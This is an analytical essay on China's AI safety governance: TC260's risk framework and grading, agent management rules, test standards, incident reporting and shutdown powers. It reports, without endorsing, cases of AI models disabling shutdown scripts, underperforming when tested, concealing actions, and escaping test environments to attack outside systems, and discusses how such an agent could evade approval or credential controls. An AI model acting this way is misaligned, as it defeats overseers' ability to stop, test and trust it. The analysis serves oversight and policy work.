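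A box in the text describes three kinds of case, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming any company. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script when users told them to shut down, and carried on with the task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or disguised what they had already done, to get a more favourable result. In the last kind, models trying to raise their test scores used flaws in the test environment to escape from it and break into real systems outside. This last description closely matches the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

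TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control and interrupt a system, and whether safety tests measure what they should. Unreliable tests would affect the whole Framework, because an evaluator who relies on test results will grade a model's risk too low if the model has hidden what it can do. The error will be largest for the models that are best at hiding their capabilities.

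Another inherent risk is that safety mechanisms may not work, and TC260 criticises both closed and open-weight models on this point. The maker of a closed model designs its safeguards alone. The rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them, users cannot adjust them, and the safeguards are poor at telling situations apart. Hugging Face encountered this last problem when it investigated the July attack. With an open-weight model, others can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot send a fix to every copy.

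TC260 lists the weaknesses of open and closed models side by side without ranking them, which is convenient for a country whose developers publish so many of their models. But the two sets of weaknesses are not equally serious. For the gravest kinds of misuse, those of open models are harder to repair. The maker of a closed model can correct a bad safeguard for all its users in one update, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

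TC260 also counts the data that agents read among the inherent risks. Attackers can poison training data, or plant false material in a knowledge base, a web page or an agent's memory while the model is in use. The Korean outlet OhmyNews notes that the third edition discusses a commercial form, in which people write web content for AI systems to pick up and repeat.

Application risks arise when people use AI badly, carelessly or to cause harm. The third edition puts agents in a separate group, with four kinds of risk. An agent may have excessive permissions or have its credentials stolen; it may misunderstand the user's intention or have its goal redirected by an attacker; its tools may return false results; and its memory may be wrong, poisoned or stolen. An agent that books the wrong flight because of a doctored web page would fall under several of these.

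Robots and other AI-controlled machines also have their own group of risks, in which TC260 includes confused sensors, physical injury, emotional dependence on humanlike machines, and failures that spread from one machine through a fleet. A third group covers attacks on computer networks. AI lets attackers give orders in ordinary language, and it weakens defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples. The last risk in this group is that an agent with a legitimate task may cross a boundary, decide by itself to attack, and carry the attack out, in severe cases causing widespread incidents without warning.

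Derivative risks are the effects of AI on society, the natural environment, culture and ethics. They include the strain that AI's energy use puts on China's carbon targets and the possibility that AI will leave human control altogether. A general loss of control might produce no early data, unlike power consumption, which grows gradually and is easy to measure.

The classes overlap, and a single incident can fall into all three. If an agent escapes from a test and attacks a live server, the escape is an inherent risk because it is unexpected behaviour, and the attack is an application risk. If people cannot stop the agent, the result is also a derivative risk. TC260 arranges its technical remedies by class, so a company that files the incident under only one would miss the remedies listed under the other two. The model's developer and the agent's operator could also each reasonably treat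 the incident as the other's responsibility.

TC260 lists the disruption of supplies of chips, software and tools by "certain countries" as an inherent risk of AI. The item does not belong in that class, because an export ban is a decision by a foreign government and not a flaw in a model. Its inclusion shows that the classes serve as a list of official concerns as well as a technical analysis. OhmyNews considers it the most notable clause of the third edition and takes it as a sign that China counts American technology controls among the dangers of AI. That observation is fair, although TC260 had already put much the same complaint in the same class in 2024.

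### From three dimensions to five levels

Under version 3.0, a risk's grade depends on dimensions that include the application scenario (its setting and purpose), the level of intelligence (how capable and autonomous the system is) and the scale of use (how widely people use it). The same language model would get a low grade when it suggests recipes to a few hundred people and a higher one when it recommends drug doses across a national hospital network. The measures taken should then match the grade.

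The grades date from the second edition of the Framework, although OhmyNews lists them as new in the third. SESEC gives the five as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. In Chinese, the top four have the same names that the authorities use to rank accidents and public emergencies. A 2007 State Council regulation sets numerical thresholds for industrial accidents, which belong to the top rank if they kill at least 30 people, seriously injure at least 100 or cause direct losses of 100 million yuan. Appendix 1 of the Framework sets out grading "principles" and leaves the details to rules for each industry.

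On 15 July 2026, TC260's secretariat published for comment a draft national standard that sets out a method for classifying and grading AI applications. Mok (2026) lists the draft for lawyers in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. According to China Briefing, a developer or operator first describes the application's setting, such as finance or health care; its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something by itself; and its capability and autonomy. The company then considers the probability and severity of harm in each of five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The overall level is the highest grade that applies.

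To illustrate that last rule, suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule its operating theatres. It grades the application as low for cognition, general for information and cyber systems, relatively serious for ethics, and major for the physical world, because a wrong schedule could delay an urgent operation. The application as a whole is then graded major. The four milder grades do not lower the overall grade, which is a sensible precaution when the most serious risk involves people's lives.

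The draft differs slightly from the Framework. As China Briefing describes it, the draft lists task as an attribute instead of scale of use. Scale presumably still affects severity, since a fault that reaches more people does more damage. But the change makes the method better suited to an application that has few users but does dangerous work, such as a control system in a single chemical plant.

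China Briefing advises companies to learn the grading logic early and design products for a target level, because changing a live application to lower its grade would cost far more. This is good commercial advice, and following it can also improve safety if a company removes a risky function to reach a lower grade. But a company could also seek a lower grade by understating what its product does. The draft calls for companies to reassess their applications as circumstances change, which helps prevent this only if somebody checks the reassessments.

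The draft is not yet a standard, and when it becomes one, it will probably be a recommended one. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, fourteen months after release. The year may be an error, because 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after release, a much more common consultation period.

A bigger difficulty is that both the Framework's dimensions and the draft's attributes suit applications better than models. A powerful model that a company is still testing has no customers, sector or scale of use, so only one of the Framework's three dimensions, the level of intelligence, would raise its grade. Yet the cases in TC260's box include models that broke out of tests before anyone had deployed them. The 2024 proposal to register systems above a capability threshold would have suited such models better if TC260 had specified the threshold.

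### The appendix on agents

Appendix 2 of version 3.0 is a framework for managing the risks of agents from creation to retirement. OhmyNews compares it to the way an employer manages staff. The operator gives each agent its own identity, so that records show which agent did what. Each agent receives only the permissions its task requires, a rule known in security engineering as least privilege. A person must approve high-risk operations. When retiring an agent, the operator withdraws its credentials and ends any processes still running.

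As an illustration, a company might use an agent to buy office supplies. The agent would have its own login and could search catalogues and prepare orders, but it could not read the payroll. It might place orders below a certain amount by itself, while a manager would have to approve larger ones. When the company no longer needed the agent, a technician would cancel the login and make sure that no copy was still placing orders.

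These steps address several of the agent risks that TC260 lists. A separate identity makes impersonation easier to detect, and narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials. Human approval can catch an agent that has misunderstood its instructions. China has also issued GB/Z 185-2026, a document on agent identity. Its GB/Z code marks it as guidance, which is even weaker in form than a recommended standard.

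Separate accounts, least privilege and cancelling old credentials are ordinary practice for any software that runs on a company's network, and they are unsurprising from TC260, a cybersecurity committee. The new step is applying these measures to programs that choose their own next step. OhmyNews probably reads too much into them when it concludes that China has redefined the agent as an actor inside an organisation and moved the unit of governance from the model to the actor.

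Controls such as manager approval and login cancellation work well against an agent that is careless or that an outsider has hijacked. They are less reliable against the models TC260 describes in the Framework's list of inherent risks, which disable shutdown scripts, take permissions nobody gave them and conceal what they have done. Such an agent could place an order by a route that avoids the manager's approval, or keep working through a second login after the first is cancelled. The controls hold only if the systems that issue identities and record actions are out of the agent's reach.

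### Two methods for reaching a decision

After a company has classified and graded a risk, it still has to decide what to do about it. CAICT intended its sequence of system governance, risk identification, risk assessment and risk response to help with this decision. The sequence combines control over each layer of a system with management of the whole process.

The order of the steps matters most. In a hypothetical example that is not CAICT's, a bank wants a model to answer questions about loans. Under system governance, the bank would first decide who is responsible for the service and who may suspend it. To identify risks, its staff would list what could go wrong, such as a wrong interest rate, leaked personal data or unfair treatment of some applicants. They would then assess these risks by testing how often each failure happens and estimating the harm. The response might be to retrain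 the model, pass certain questions to an employee or withdraw the service. Because governance comes first, somebody already has authority to act when the test results arrive.

The assessment is the weak point, as CAICT more or less concedes. In the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT writes that AI is harder to test than conventional networks and data systems, that defences are still exploratory and that older management methods do not fit well. The report calls for a "dynamic" view of AI safety, which in practice means repeating the sequence as models and uses change. The sequence does not specify a result at which the bank would have to withdraw its service, so the bank would set that limit when it decides how much risk to accept.

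A team at Guangzhou University has tried to quantify risk assessment. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing classifications of language model risks are fragmented and that there is a gap between theory and operation in governance. Team member Fang Binxing is a computer scientist often called the father of China's Great Firewall. The paper traces risks to two triggers, a model's internal complexity and its interaction with the outside world, and sorts them into two classes, inherent and application. This classification is close to that of the 2024 Framework and has no separate class for wider effects on society.

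The team first records each risk on a standard "risk label card". AI and human experts then work together to break down real incidents into a common structure. Finally, the team grades the risks as high, medium or low with a modified version of DREAD, a scoring model that Microsoft developed for software threats in the early 2000s. Such a method is appealing because two companies with the same incident should be able to reach comparable grades and explain them.

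The original DREAD takes its name from its five factors. Damage is how bad the harm would be, and reproducibility is how reliably an attack works. Exploitability is how little effort and skill the attack takes. Affected users is the share of people it would reach, and discoverability is how easily someone could find the weakness. In one common version, an analyst scores each factor from 1 to 3 and adds the scores:

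Risk = D + R + E + A + D

A total of 12 to 15 is high, 8 to 11 medium and 5 to 7 low. The following table applies this original version to two cases, using scores invented for illustration. The modified matrix might well give different results.

| Factor | An agent escapes from a test and attacks a live server | Users trick a chatbot into revealing customers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 3 | 2 |
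| Reproducibility | 1 | 3 |
| Exploitability | 1 | 3 |
| Affected users | 3 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 9 (medium) | 13 (high) |

The data leak scores well above the escape, even though the escape could do more harm, because the leak is easy to repeat and easy to find. This ranking may be useful to someone who runs a public chatbot, for whom the leak is the more immediate problem, but it is a poor guide to rare and very severe events. Even if the analyst learned that the agent escaped in nearly every test and raised its reproducibility score to 3, the total would be 11 and the grade would still be medium.

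One problem is that Microsoft designed DREAD to rate threats from attackers. Exploitability and discoverability measure how hard an intruder has to work, but there may be no intruder when a model breaks the rules by itself. Any adaptation to language models must replace those two factors, or it will underrate the behaviour TC260 describes. Scores also vary between analysts, which is why Microsoft gave up the method within a few years. Using structured cards and several experts should reduce that variation, but the experts will still have to judge whether to give a 2 or a 3.

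The draft national standard handles part of the problem better because it uses the highest grade among all the risks instead of adding the grades up. But it still weighs probability against severity within each risk, so an assessor who believes a catastrophe is very unlikely could give it a modest grade under either method.

### Red lines, and who must stop

The clearest Chinese rule for when to stop is in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is not part of the official grading system. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the first edition in July 2025. The framework starts from what a model can do and uses two risk thresholds. The red line marks an unacceptable level of danger, and the yellow line is an earlier warning that a model is approaching it.

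The lines divide models into three zones. In the green zone, a developer may deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it should strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both. To place a model in a zone, evaluators consider its deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible together. The laboratory has used this approach to test models for abilities such as cyberattack, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception of evaluators and self-replication.

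Such a scheme can cover a model that has no users yet, because self-replication in a laboratory is a warning sign regardless of the model's eventual market. Developers also know in advance what a bad result would mean. However, a laboratory and a research group wrote the scheme, no Chinese rule obliges companies to adopt it, and the developer that would lose most from a suspension would normally be the one to announce it. Some companies have started to write their own thresholds. DeepSeek's policy on systemic risks, for example, forbids publishing the weights of its most capable models without proof of an adequate safety margin, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

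The official grades are much less definite about who must act, what they must stop and when. Version 3.0 calls for clear and separate duties for model developers, service providers and users, while the draft standard leaves the grading itself to developers and operators. What they would have to stop depends on the application, because grades are assigned to applications. The documents give almost no guidance on when to act. TC260 calls for "timely" measures against risks to national security and human survival, but that word does not make clear whether a developer whose model has just escaped from a test should halt training, cancel a release or write a report.

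The appendix on agents comes closest to specifying who must do what, and when, but it covers only individual operations. It requires a person to approve a high-risk operation before the agent carries it out. This can prevent a single harmful act, but the appendix does not specify when an operator should take the whole agent out of service, or when the developer should withdraw the underlying model from every customer.

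This vagueness has a reasonable defence. Evaluators do not agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, a numerical threshold set in 2024 might have been useless by 2026, and a committee that revises its text every year can adjust more quickly than a legislature. Wen Yuheng also argued on CCTV News that guidance can have an effect without being mandatory. He said that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies, and that companies that follow it will earn more trust from their customers. Both points hold for everyday matters such as filtering training data, where companies can do more or less and regulators can compare them.

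They are less convincing for the decision to halt a frontier model, which a developer would have to make quickly, at great expense and perhaps on disputed evidence. Regulators can suspend a generative AI service under the Interim Measures, but the Measures do not link that power to any of TC260's five levels. An inspector who agreed that a model presents an "extremely serious" risk could therefore still need a separate legal ground for stopping it.

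## What developers must do before and after release

Chinese rules attach most of a developer's duties to the public service rather than the model behind it. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts models that stay in-house, so a laboratory has nothing to file under the Measures for such a model, though the general laws on personal data, copyright and cybersecurity still apply. Most other duties start when the laboratory decides to open a chatbot to the public.

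### Training data

Article 7 of the Measures (English translation in AGORA) requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. Providers also need consent or another legal ground to train on personal information. The recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the standard in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Under the standard, a provider first takes a random sample from each source, such as a website or a data vendor, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The provider samples again after collecting the data and filters all of it before training. An assessor then checks at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be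 acceptable. The assessor also uses software to check at least 10% of the whole set, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

These percentages control the general quality of the data. A collection of one billion documents could contain 20 million unacceptable ones and still pass the software check, and both checks would almost certainly miss a single page of dangerous instructions. A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, has separate requirements for collecting, preparing and using training data, but it is also only recommended.

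Article 21 defers to other statutes on penalties for bad training data. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, the fine for a serious breach can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. That law has no general exemption for a company's internal research.

### Assessment and filing

The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before launch. Article 17 of the final text limits this requirement to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). The phrase comes from a 2018 rule on forums, chat groups and similar services. A public, general-purpose chatbot normally falls under it, while a tool that only translates engineering manuals might not.

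Article 17 also requires algorithm filing, a lighter procedure in which the provider describes its algorithm to the CAC within ten working days of launch. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* identifies three overlapping sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, so one chatbot may need several sets of paperwork.

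To file the service itself, the provider submits an assessment report, its annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions to the CAC's provincial office. The provider may do the assessment itself or, as NDTV notes, commission a third party. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from the local offices also put questions to the models. If the provincial office is satisfied, the national CAC completes the filing.

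An application that only calls a model that has already been filed can follow a shorter process and register with the local office. According to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration by 31 October 2026. Global Times' *China's MIIT to discuss AI exchanges and communication with the US side* (2023) reports that a CAC official put the number of filed models at just over 30 in November 2023.

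Registrations are growing faster than filings. At the end of June there were 988 filings and 598 registrations, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Over the next four months, filings rose by 26% and registrations by 60%. More products therefore depend on a model that someone else has tested, and a fault in one popular model can affect dozens of them at once.

The CAC completed 124 filings in July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 133 in September and October. That is more than two a day, which probably leaves little time to examine each model in depth. The announcements do not include the number of refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how often models fail or why.

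Once a service is live, its operator must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The fine for skipping algorithm filing is at most 100,000 yuan, which is small for a large company. Suspension of the service under Article 21 would cost it far more. Research models and internal tools need neither filing nor registration as long as the public cannot use them.

### The tests in the national standard

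GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary but was written to support filing. The table lists the minimum sample sizes and pass marks.

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
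| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 1,000 questions come from a bank of at least 2,000, which the provider must update every month. The bank covers 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20.

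A model fails if it refuses more than one in twenty of the questions it should answer, which include ones on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A provider therefore cannot pass by teaching its model to avoid politics, because the model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, so a model could pass despite failing every question on a risk that few questions cover. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 20 about privacy. A random draw of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A model that failed all ten could still pass, because the standard allows 100 unacceptable answers. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, though it would require more questions on the less common risks.

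Developers can also train for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require the provider to keep the final test questions out of training. A high score may then show that the model has learned the answers to familiar questions. The monthly updates reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard. They know how models work in practice, but they also have an interest in a test their products can pass. CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

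### What a sample can show

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each answer, and the answers are independent, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, an assessor who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing the failure (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). The assessor would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a model passes all 1,000 tests, the result is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about three in 1,000.

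Rare failures matter in China because so many people use generative AI. The country had 602 million users in December 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025*). If each of them asked one question a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would happen about 60,000 times a day. That rate would be tolerable for clumsy wording, but much less so for answers that encourage suicide.

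The 1,000-question test is designed to separate generally acceptable models from generally poor ones, and it does this well. A model with a true rate of 8% unacceptable answers would pass about 99 times in 100, while one with a true rate of 12% would pass only about three times in 100. The refusal test is less precise because it uses only 300 questions. A model that wrongly answers 7% of the questions it should refuse would pass about one time in ten.

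The assumption of independence can both overstate and understate the risk. Test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so they will expose some failures sooner than ordinary conversation would. But asking each question once does not imitate a determined attacker, who can rephrase a request hundreds of times until the model complies.

The risk of failure is higher for agents because one task involves many actions. If each action has one chance in 10,000 of going seriously wrong and a task takes 50 actions, about one task in 200 will fail. Random questions are an inefficient way to look for such failures. A specialist who spends a week trying to make an agent misuse one tool will usually learn more than an assessor with 30,000 stock questions.

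### Labels, complaints and harmful output

After launch, the provider must attach the visible and hidden labels set out in the CAC's 2025 labelling measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025. The height of the text in an image's visible label must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. The hidden label in the file's metadata identifies the provider and gives the content a number.

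An exemption lets a user ask for a copy without the visible label if the user agreement makes clear that the duty to label now falls on the user. The provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The labelling measures set no fine of their own and leave punishment to existing laws. They forbid malicious removal of labels, but anyone can crop a picture and many programs strip metadata when they save a file, so labels are more useful for honest publishers than against fraud.

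Article 15 of the Interim Measures requires providers to give users a convenient way to complain, a published procedure and a time limit for replies, which the provider chooses. Under GB/T 45654, providers must also employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Their work includes analysing complaints and keeping up with national policy. Dissatisfied users can also complain directly to the authorities under Article 18 of the Interim Measures.

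Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop producing and spreading it, correct the model (for example, by further training), and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law, the provider must warn the user or restrict the account, keep records, and report. The article requires prompt action but sets no deadline in hours. Article 21 sets the penalties, and internal systems are exempt.

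The standard also calls for a new internal assessment after every "important" update. It does not define "important", so the developer decides which updates need one. This makes compliance easier for a company that changes its model every few weeks.

### Newer rules

The newer rules extend beyond the text that models write to users' attachment to chatbots and the actions of AI agents. The rules vary greatly in legal force.

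| Rule | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since 1 January 2026 | An article on AI addressed to the state; higher fines for security failures |
| Rules on human-like services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Duties to users of companion chatbots |
| Policy on agents from the CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Issued 8 May 2026 | Advice to developers, without penalties |
| MIIT notice on devices with built-in agents | Issued in autumn 2026 | Checks before network access and before updates |
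| Mandatory standard for agents | Planned; drafting approved in July 2026 | Would bind providers of public agents |
| General AI law | Planned; no official draft published | Unknown |

The new article in the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to support algorithm research, build computing facilities, and strengthen ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives developers no new tasks. The amendment's higher penalties matter more to them, since the most serious security failures can now cost a company up to 10 million yuan. The revision also tied the law more closely to China's data protection statutes, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*.

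Human-like services are chatbots that imitate a personality and keep their users company. The CAC's draft rules of December 2025 proposed that these services remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over the conversation when a user talks about suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use them for emotional companionship. Services with at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment. These proposals address dependence that grows over months, which testing under GB/T 45654 would probably miss because it examines 1,000 separate answers.

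The final rules affected products before taking effect. In early July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen took their agent features offline, and users complained of a "one-size-fits-all" cut, according to a headline beside Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地* (2026). The South China Morning Post linked the withdrawal of these humanlike custom agents to the coming rules. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, the CAC listed one as humanlike.

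The May policy on agents is a set of implementation opinions, as shown by the title of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Such opinions bind officials more than companies, although CNA describes the policy's safeguards, such as the user's final say, as requirements. The policy also has an industrial purpose. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes it as part of the "AI plus" programme to spread the technology.

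MIIT's notice covers phones, tablets, watches and similar devices sold with an agent already installed, according to Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规* (2026). The manufacturer must show during network access testing that the agent works properly with the device, and must assess the risk that criminals will use it for fraud. An app's developer must declare whether agents may operate the app, and nobody may force access without the developer's consent.

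Before sending an agent update to devices already in use, the company must give MIIT a plan that states the timing, the number and type of users, the purpose and the data protection measures. After a trial, the company reports the results, and experts assess them before it can formally offer the updated service. This is close to a staged release under official supervision. MIIT can enforce these requirements because phones need the ministry's permission to connect to Chinese networks. It has no such power over a model on a laboratory's own servers.

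Work on the mandatory standard for agents began in July, when the national standards authority approved the project. The CAC is in charge, and China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre lead the drafting, according to Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026). The article lists the dangers as leaked information, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and agents departing from the user's intention. It says the requirements will be ones that laboratories can test. The standard would apply to agents offered to the public, so it would not cover an agent that broke out of a company's private test.

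A general AI law is further away. The State Council included an AI bill in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that the national legislature promised only more research on AI legislation in its March 2026 annual report. In its May 2026 plan, the State Council promised faster work on comprehensive legislation, but *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (National Law Review, 2026) lists 14 bills due for submission, and none is an AI law.

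In November the NDRC again promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no single national law on AI. Such a law could, for example, set its own large fines or cover powerful models before release, which the Interim Measures cannot do. Nothing published so far commits the government to either step.

### Do the tests mainly police content?

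A common objection to the Chinese system is that its tests mainly check what a model says, and the text of GB/T 45654 largely supports this. None of the standard's 31 risks is the ability to break into computers, help build a biological weapon or escape from a test environment. An assessor could count bomb-making instructions as prohibited content, but judging that answer would reveal little about what the model could do with tools.

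The official meaning of safety is also openly political. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* notes that safety in the draft standard for training data covers people's physical safety and the prevention of disinformation, but also the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. The minimum sizes for keyword lists reflect the same priority. The standard requires at least 200 blocked keywords for each risk under "socialist core values" and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for the other groups.

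Beyond content controls, GB/T 45654 requires developers to audit their code, check models for hidden backdoors and monitor user input for attacks.

The newer agent duties answer the objection better because they concern actions. If the mandatory standard includes good tests of permissions and tool use, a public agent will have to act safely as well as produce acceptable content. But the standard does not exist yet, the May policy carries no penalties, and the pledge that Huawei, Tencent and others signed in November is voluntary. MIIT's notice has real force, but only over a narrow class of products.

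For now, the objection is mostly right about the tests a chatbot must pass before release. A chatbot that gives too many unacceptable answers can fail its assessment under a published pass mark, but there is no comparable mark for an agent that takes permissions nobody gave it. The objection is becoming less accurate about the direction of policy.

### Reporting, early warning and the power to stop

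Official speeches call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and general cybersecurity law already provides much of this. Under CAC measures in force since 1 November 2025, an ordinary company must report a "relatively major" cybersecurity incident to the CAC's provincial office within four hours. Examples include a leak of more than one million people's personal information and a direct loss of more than five million yuan. The provincial office must inform the national CAC of incidents in the two highest grades within one hour.

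Operators of critical infrastructure have shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. A power company would have to report to its supervising department and the police within one hour, and for the most serious incidents that department has 30 minutes to tell the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. The authorities can punish late or false reports more heavily and reduce or waive penalties for a company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. This is a sensible incentive because the company may be the only one that knows what happened.

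Suppose a shopping agent starts attacking a payment company's servers at noon. Its operator notices at 2 p.m. and blocks it. If the damage makes the incident relatively major, the operator has until 6 p.m. to tell the provincial office. For a more serious incident, the national CAC would know by 7 p.m. This is quick for a government, but an agent can do a lot in seven hours, so the operator has to be able to stop it without waiting for instructions.

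The deadline also starts only when somebody discovers the incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but the company says it found out on 20 July that they were probably responsible. A four-hour rule would have made no difference before then. Early detection depends on records of what each agent did and on staff who examine them. The May policy calls for better detection but sets no detailed requirements for either.

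Another gap is that the reporting duty depends on damage. The measures can apply to a laboratory that offers no public service, because they cover anyone who runs a network in China. But if an agent escapes from its test environment and staff catch it before it harms anything, the laboratory may not have to report it. An early warning system would need reports of such cases so that other developers could look for the same behaviour. TC260's 2025 emergency guide has its own reporting thresholds for generative AI, but it is advisory and concentrates on harm to users and society.

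Several authorities could order a shutdown. Regulators can suspend a service under the Interim Measures. The Emergency Response Law lets the government handling an emergency restrict the use of equipment and halt business activities that could spread the harm. The Cybersecurity Law allows restrictions on communications in a particular area during a grave threat to public order, with the State Council's approval.

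None of the AI rules expressly empowers an official to stop a training run. The Emergency Response Law might provide that power, but somebody would first have to decide that the behaviour of an unreleased model was an emergency. The national emergency plan of 2025 mentions AI safety. The legislature amended the Emergency Response Law on 6 November 2026 in a package of 15 laws, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not connect that change with AI.

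A workable system would need a duty to report dangerous behaviour before it causes damage, including behaviour seen in laboratories, and a named authority that could order a response within minutes or hours. Developers would also need the technical means to carry out the order. For a hosted model, this means cutting off access and stopping any agents still running. No Chinese authority can shut down copies of an open-weight model that people abroad have already downloaded.

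### The chatbots that waited

In 2023, release delays could last more than five months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March, but for months people could use it only by invitation. The company opened it to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. CNA reports that companies released a number of major products once the rules were in force.

The delay was costly for Chinese developers, because ChatGPT was attracting users around the world and each of them had reason to be first in its home market. They waited anyway, which shows that control over public access works even under strong commercial pressure. The withdrawal of agent features in July 2026 shows that large companies will also take down a product that people are already using.

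Neither case shows that China would stop a model because of what it can do. In 2023 the companies were waiting for rules and permission, and no regulator had announced that a model had failed a test of dangerous capabilities. Delaying a few new chatbots was also easier than suspending a model that hundreds of registered applications depend on would be. The wait did not slow development much, either. In June 2023, two months before the public could use Ernie Bot freely, Baidu announced a new version of the model behind it.

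## Coordinated research and shared testing

In China, universities, state laboratories and ministry institutes each do part of the work of identifying dangerous models, which has to happen before a regulator can stop them. They have begun to cooperate, mostly voluntarily, but none of them can require a developer to hand over a model.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The closest thing to a national research body is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which eight universities and institutes launched in February 2025 during an international AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name uses "research network" (研究网络), a better description than "association". The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) names the founders, and the table lists them with something each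 contributes.

| Founder | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The association's address, and several of its best-known experts |
| Peking University | Research on deception by AI systems |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | A shared platform for attacking and defending models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Co-host of the launch in Paris |
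| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research on AI ethics, governance and safety |
| CAICT | Regular test rounds for companies |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Services to government and trade associations |

The association has no regulatory power. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes and to advise the government. Singer and colleagues saw no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, and it did not test models itself. Its relationship with the government was unclear. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who publicly presented the association, wrote that it had government support but did not name a sponsor. Singer and colleagues suggest that the sponsor may have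 been the NDRC, China's economic planning agency.

Domestic politics did much to shape the association's form. In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become China's AI safety institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent one. A network allowed the government to recognise many of the leading experts without choosing among the groups. The most surprising founder is CCID, an industrial development body under MIIT with little track record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues think it may have been included to provide administrative support or to represent development interests.

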